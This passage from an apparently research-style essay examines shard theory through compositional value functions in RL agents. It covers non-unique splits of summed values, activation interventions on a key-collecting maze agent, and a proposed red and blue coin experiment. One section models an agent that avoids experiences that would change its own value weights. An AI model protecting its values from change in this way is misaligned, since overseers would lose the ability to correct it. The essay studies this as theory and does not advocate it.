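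Even a clear effect could come from errors in estimating distance. In many mazes, straight-line distance is a decent guide to walking distance, so a network that estimates walking distance poorly might rely on it. Its value estimates would then be systematically wrong, which is different from having a stronger preference for cheese when it looks close. Peli favors a shard-like description but allows that some simple utility function may turn out to work. The statistics also cover only one choice per maze, made where the agent's paths to the cheese and the corner divide, so they can't show whether its priorities shift as it walks.

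However, finding a total afterwards that fits the agent's behavior proves little because, as with the option keyboard, weights that can vary freely with the state can represent almost any state-based reward. The reply is informative only if the reward inferred from some mazes predicts what the agent does in others.

In *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents*, one participant argues that shards describe today's language models fairly well but that more capable systems will probably become coherent maximizers. If so, theorems about a total reward would fit better than they do now, although they still wouldn't identify the reward.

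### Values that grew up in one network

Most of the results in the table assume that the components are optimized separately, but the parts of a neural network learn from the same updates, while the combined policy chooses the actions. Sums whose components are trained jointly match a network more closely, though those components are less like lasting values.

I find the defense of the separate models surprisingly convincing here. Suppose an agent trains in some buildings where only L gives a reward and in others where only R does. The two forecasts may share a network, but each still predicts the reward from pursuing one goal alone, because the agent always did that in training. If the network adds the forecasts when the agent first enters the hall with two exits, the agent stands still. The waiting-forever result is thus a prediction about what happens when two separately learned values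 are first combined.

Further training in the hall should correct this, since waiting earns nothing. This fits the claim that reinforcement makes plans more consistent over time. So the separate models may be most useful for agents in unfamiliar situations, and the joint models for agents in situations they have practiced.

### Many ways to split a sum

Suppose somebody finds two functions that add up to an agent's action values, and one looks like L and the other like R. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because for any function $f$,

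$$Q_L(s,a) + Q_R(s,a) = \left[Q_L(s,a) + f(s,a)\right] + \left[Q_R(s,a) - f(s,a)\right].$$

In the hall, the jointly trained values can be split in at least two ways that both sound sensible.

| Action in the hall | L | R | "Leave now" | "Hold out" | Sum of either pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left exit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Right exit | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Wait | 0.6075 | 0.6075 | 0 | 1.215 | 1.215 |
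| Step down | 0.675 | 0.675 | 0 | 1.35 | 1.35 |

One pair of value functions describes an agent with two goals, and the other describes an agent with an impatient part and a patient part. Both pairs predict the same behavior, as does a single undivided value function. Taking the maximum of the values has a similar problem, since lowering any value that isn't the largest for its action doesn't change the predicted behavior.

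Additional constraints can remove the ambiguity. Given L's reward, the agent's policy and the discount, only one function correctly forecasts L's return, so "leave now" can't be a version of L. But an engineer can calculate that forecast for any agent, even one whose network contains nothing like it. Similarly, known features make the split unique but don't show that the agent's network contains it.

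Interventions are better evidence, because if L and R are separate parts of the network, disabling one should remove its influence and leave the other's intact. In the cheese maze, researchers could change where the agent went by switching off particular channels in the network. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* describes a similar study of an agent that has to collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, before it can reach a gem. In this agent, the same channels served every target, with different levels of activity, and the researchers did not find a separate set for each key.

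The researchers then put the keys and the gem in the four arms of a cross-shaped maze without locks. Without intervention, the agent went for the blue key first 93% of the time. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer made it go for the green key first 94% of the time. Setting the activations to zero in three of the arms sent the agent to the fourth every time. When the researchers shuffled the keys, the agent still avoided the zeroed arms.

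This mechanism gates places in the maze rather than values. It shows that an agent can switch between targets without a separate component for each one. The evidence comes from a small network, mostly at a single point in its training. Adding large amounts to the activations pushed them outside their normal range, though setting them to zero did not. The keys are also successive stages of one task, so they never compete the way doughnuts and thinness do.

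### Values that change and protect themselves

Shard theory is largely about how values form. It also claims that strategic shards may steer the agent away from situations that would strengthen competing shards. Most combination rules take components that have already been learned and apply the same formula at every step. The option keyboard and Moskovitz and colleagues' shrinking rewards let priorities change, but no component in either method acts to preserve its own influence.

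An ordinary value function can represent such behavior if the state includes the weights. Suppose an agent can walk home past a bakery or through a park. A doughnut has a value of 1 in the agent's doughnut component and −2 in its thinness component, and both components start with a weight of 1. Walking past the bakery raises the doughnut component's weight to 3. The next day, somebody offers the agent a doughnut. It will accept if it walked past the bakery, because $3 \times 1 - 2 = 1$, and refuse if it walked through the park, because $1 - 2 = -1$.

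With a discount of 0.9, components that forecast this correctly value the bakery route at 0.9 for doughnuts and −1.8 for thinness. The sum at today's weights is −0.9, against 0 for the park, so the agent goes through the park and avoids becoming a doughnut eater. If the agent instead used the weights it would have after visiting the bakery, the bakery route would be worth $0.9 \times (3-2) = 0.9$ and the agent would take it. Whether the agent protects its present priorities therefore depends on whether it uses them to judge its future behavior.

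So the mathematics can represent an agent that protects its own values from change, but the agent would have to know how its experiences change its weights. In normal training, those changes happen in the network's parameters, outside the environment that the agent learns to predict. None of the methods in the table explains how an agent would learn about these changes.

### What the methods are still good for

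Some of the methods provide better terms for describing context-bound learned values. MacGlashan and colleagues' measure of influence and W-learning's potential loss both distinguish an influential value from one that is merely large, and Boolean composition can be used to specify which outcomes would satisfy an agent.

Other models make predictions about conflict. Averaging and the divergence correction suggest that problems will arise when an early choice rules out one of the goals, as in the tricky tasks. Todorov's composition predicts that an agent will change goals after being pushed past the midpoint. The option keyboard mainly gives a reason not to infer an agent's aims from its momentary priorities.

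GPI is particularly easy to test, because an agent that reuses old policies should adapt immediately when prices change but miss compromises like the stairs. The kind of task psychologists used to distinguish policy reuse from planning in people would also work for a trained network.

### An experiment with red and blue coins

Researchers could train networks with a discount factor of 0.9 in many small buildings that have coins at the exits. Every coin is worth 0.25, and each building has only red coins or only blue ones. Nine out of ten buildings with red coins have stone walls, and nine out of ten with blue coins have wooden walls, so the walls predict the coins' color but don't affect their worth.

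The researchers then switch off learning and test each network in a version of the hall with the same rewards as the original example: four red coins at the left exit, four blue coins at the right exit, and three of each at the lower exit. The agent starts some trials in the hall and others on the landing, and the researchers vary the walls.

| How the network combines colors | From the hall | From the landing | Effect of changing the walls |
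|---|---|---|---|
| Adds the coins, then plans | Takes the stairs | Lower exit | None |
| Plans for each color, then adds the action values | Waits | Climbs back up, then waits | None |
| GPI over "get red" and "get blue" policies | Either side exit | Lower exit | None |
| Takes the larger of the two colors' values | Either side exit | Climbs back up | None |
| Uses the walls as a strong gate | Exit with the favored color | Climbs back up | Switches exits |

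The top two rows differ only in whether the network adds before or after it plans. This difference matters for the idea that several values steer one planner. A network might plausibly contain a planner. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* cites studies of an agent that had learned to search many steps ahead although its designers had not built in a planner.

A weak gate would be harder to spot, because it would look like a sum with unequal weights. The researchers could put the agent at a fork with red coins on one side and vary the number of blue coins on the other until the agent chose each side equally often. If the walls act as a gate, that number will differ between stone and wooden buildings. They would also need to repeat the training from many random starting points, since networks with equally good training scores might combine the colors differently.

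Behavior in the hall still can't show that the network has separate parts for red and blue, because a network that ignores color and counts coins would take the stairs too. To test for them, the researchers could keep training the agents in mixed halls until they reliably take the stairs, then disable whatever carries information about red coins inside the network. A network that adds coins before planning should then plan for blue alone. From the landing, it would climb back up to the right exit, worth 0.9, instead of taking the lower exit, worth 0.75.

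A network that adds finished forecasts should take the lower exit. Its blue forecast was learned while both colors counted, so it is still based on the agent coming back down the stairs after returning to the hall, and climbing up is worth only 0.6075. If disabling red disrupts the pursuit of blue coins as much as the pursuit of red ones, the network probably handles both colors with shared machinery, as the key-collecting agent did. Separate red and blue values would then describe the network's behavior without matching separate parts inside it.
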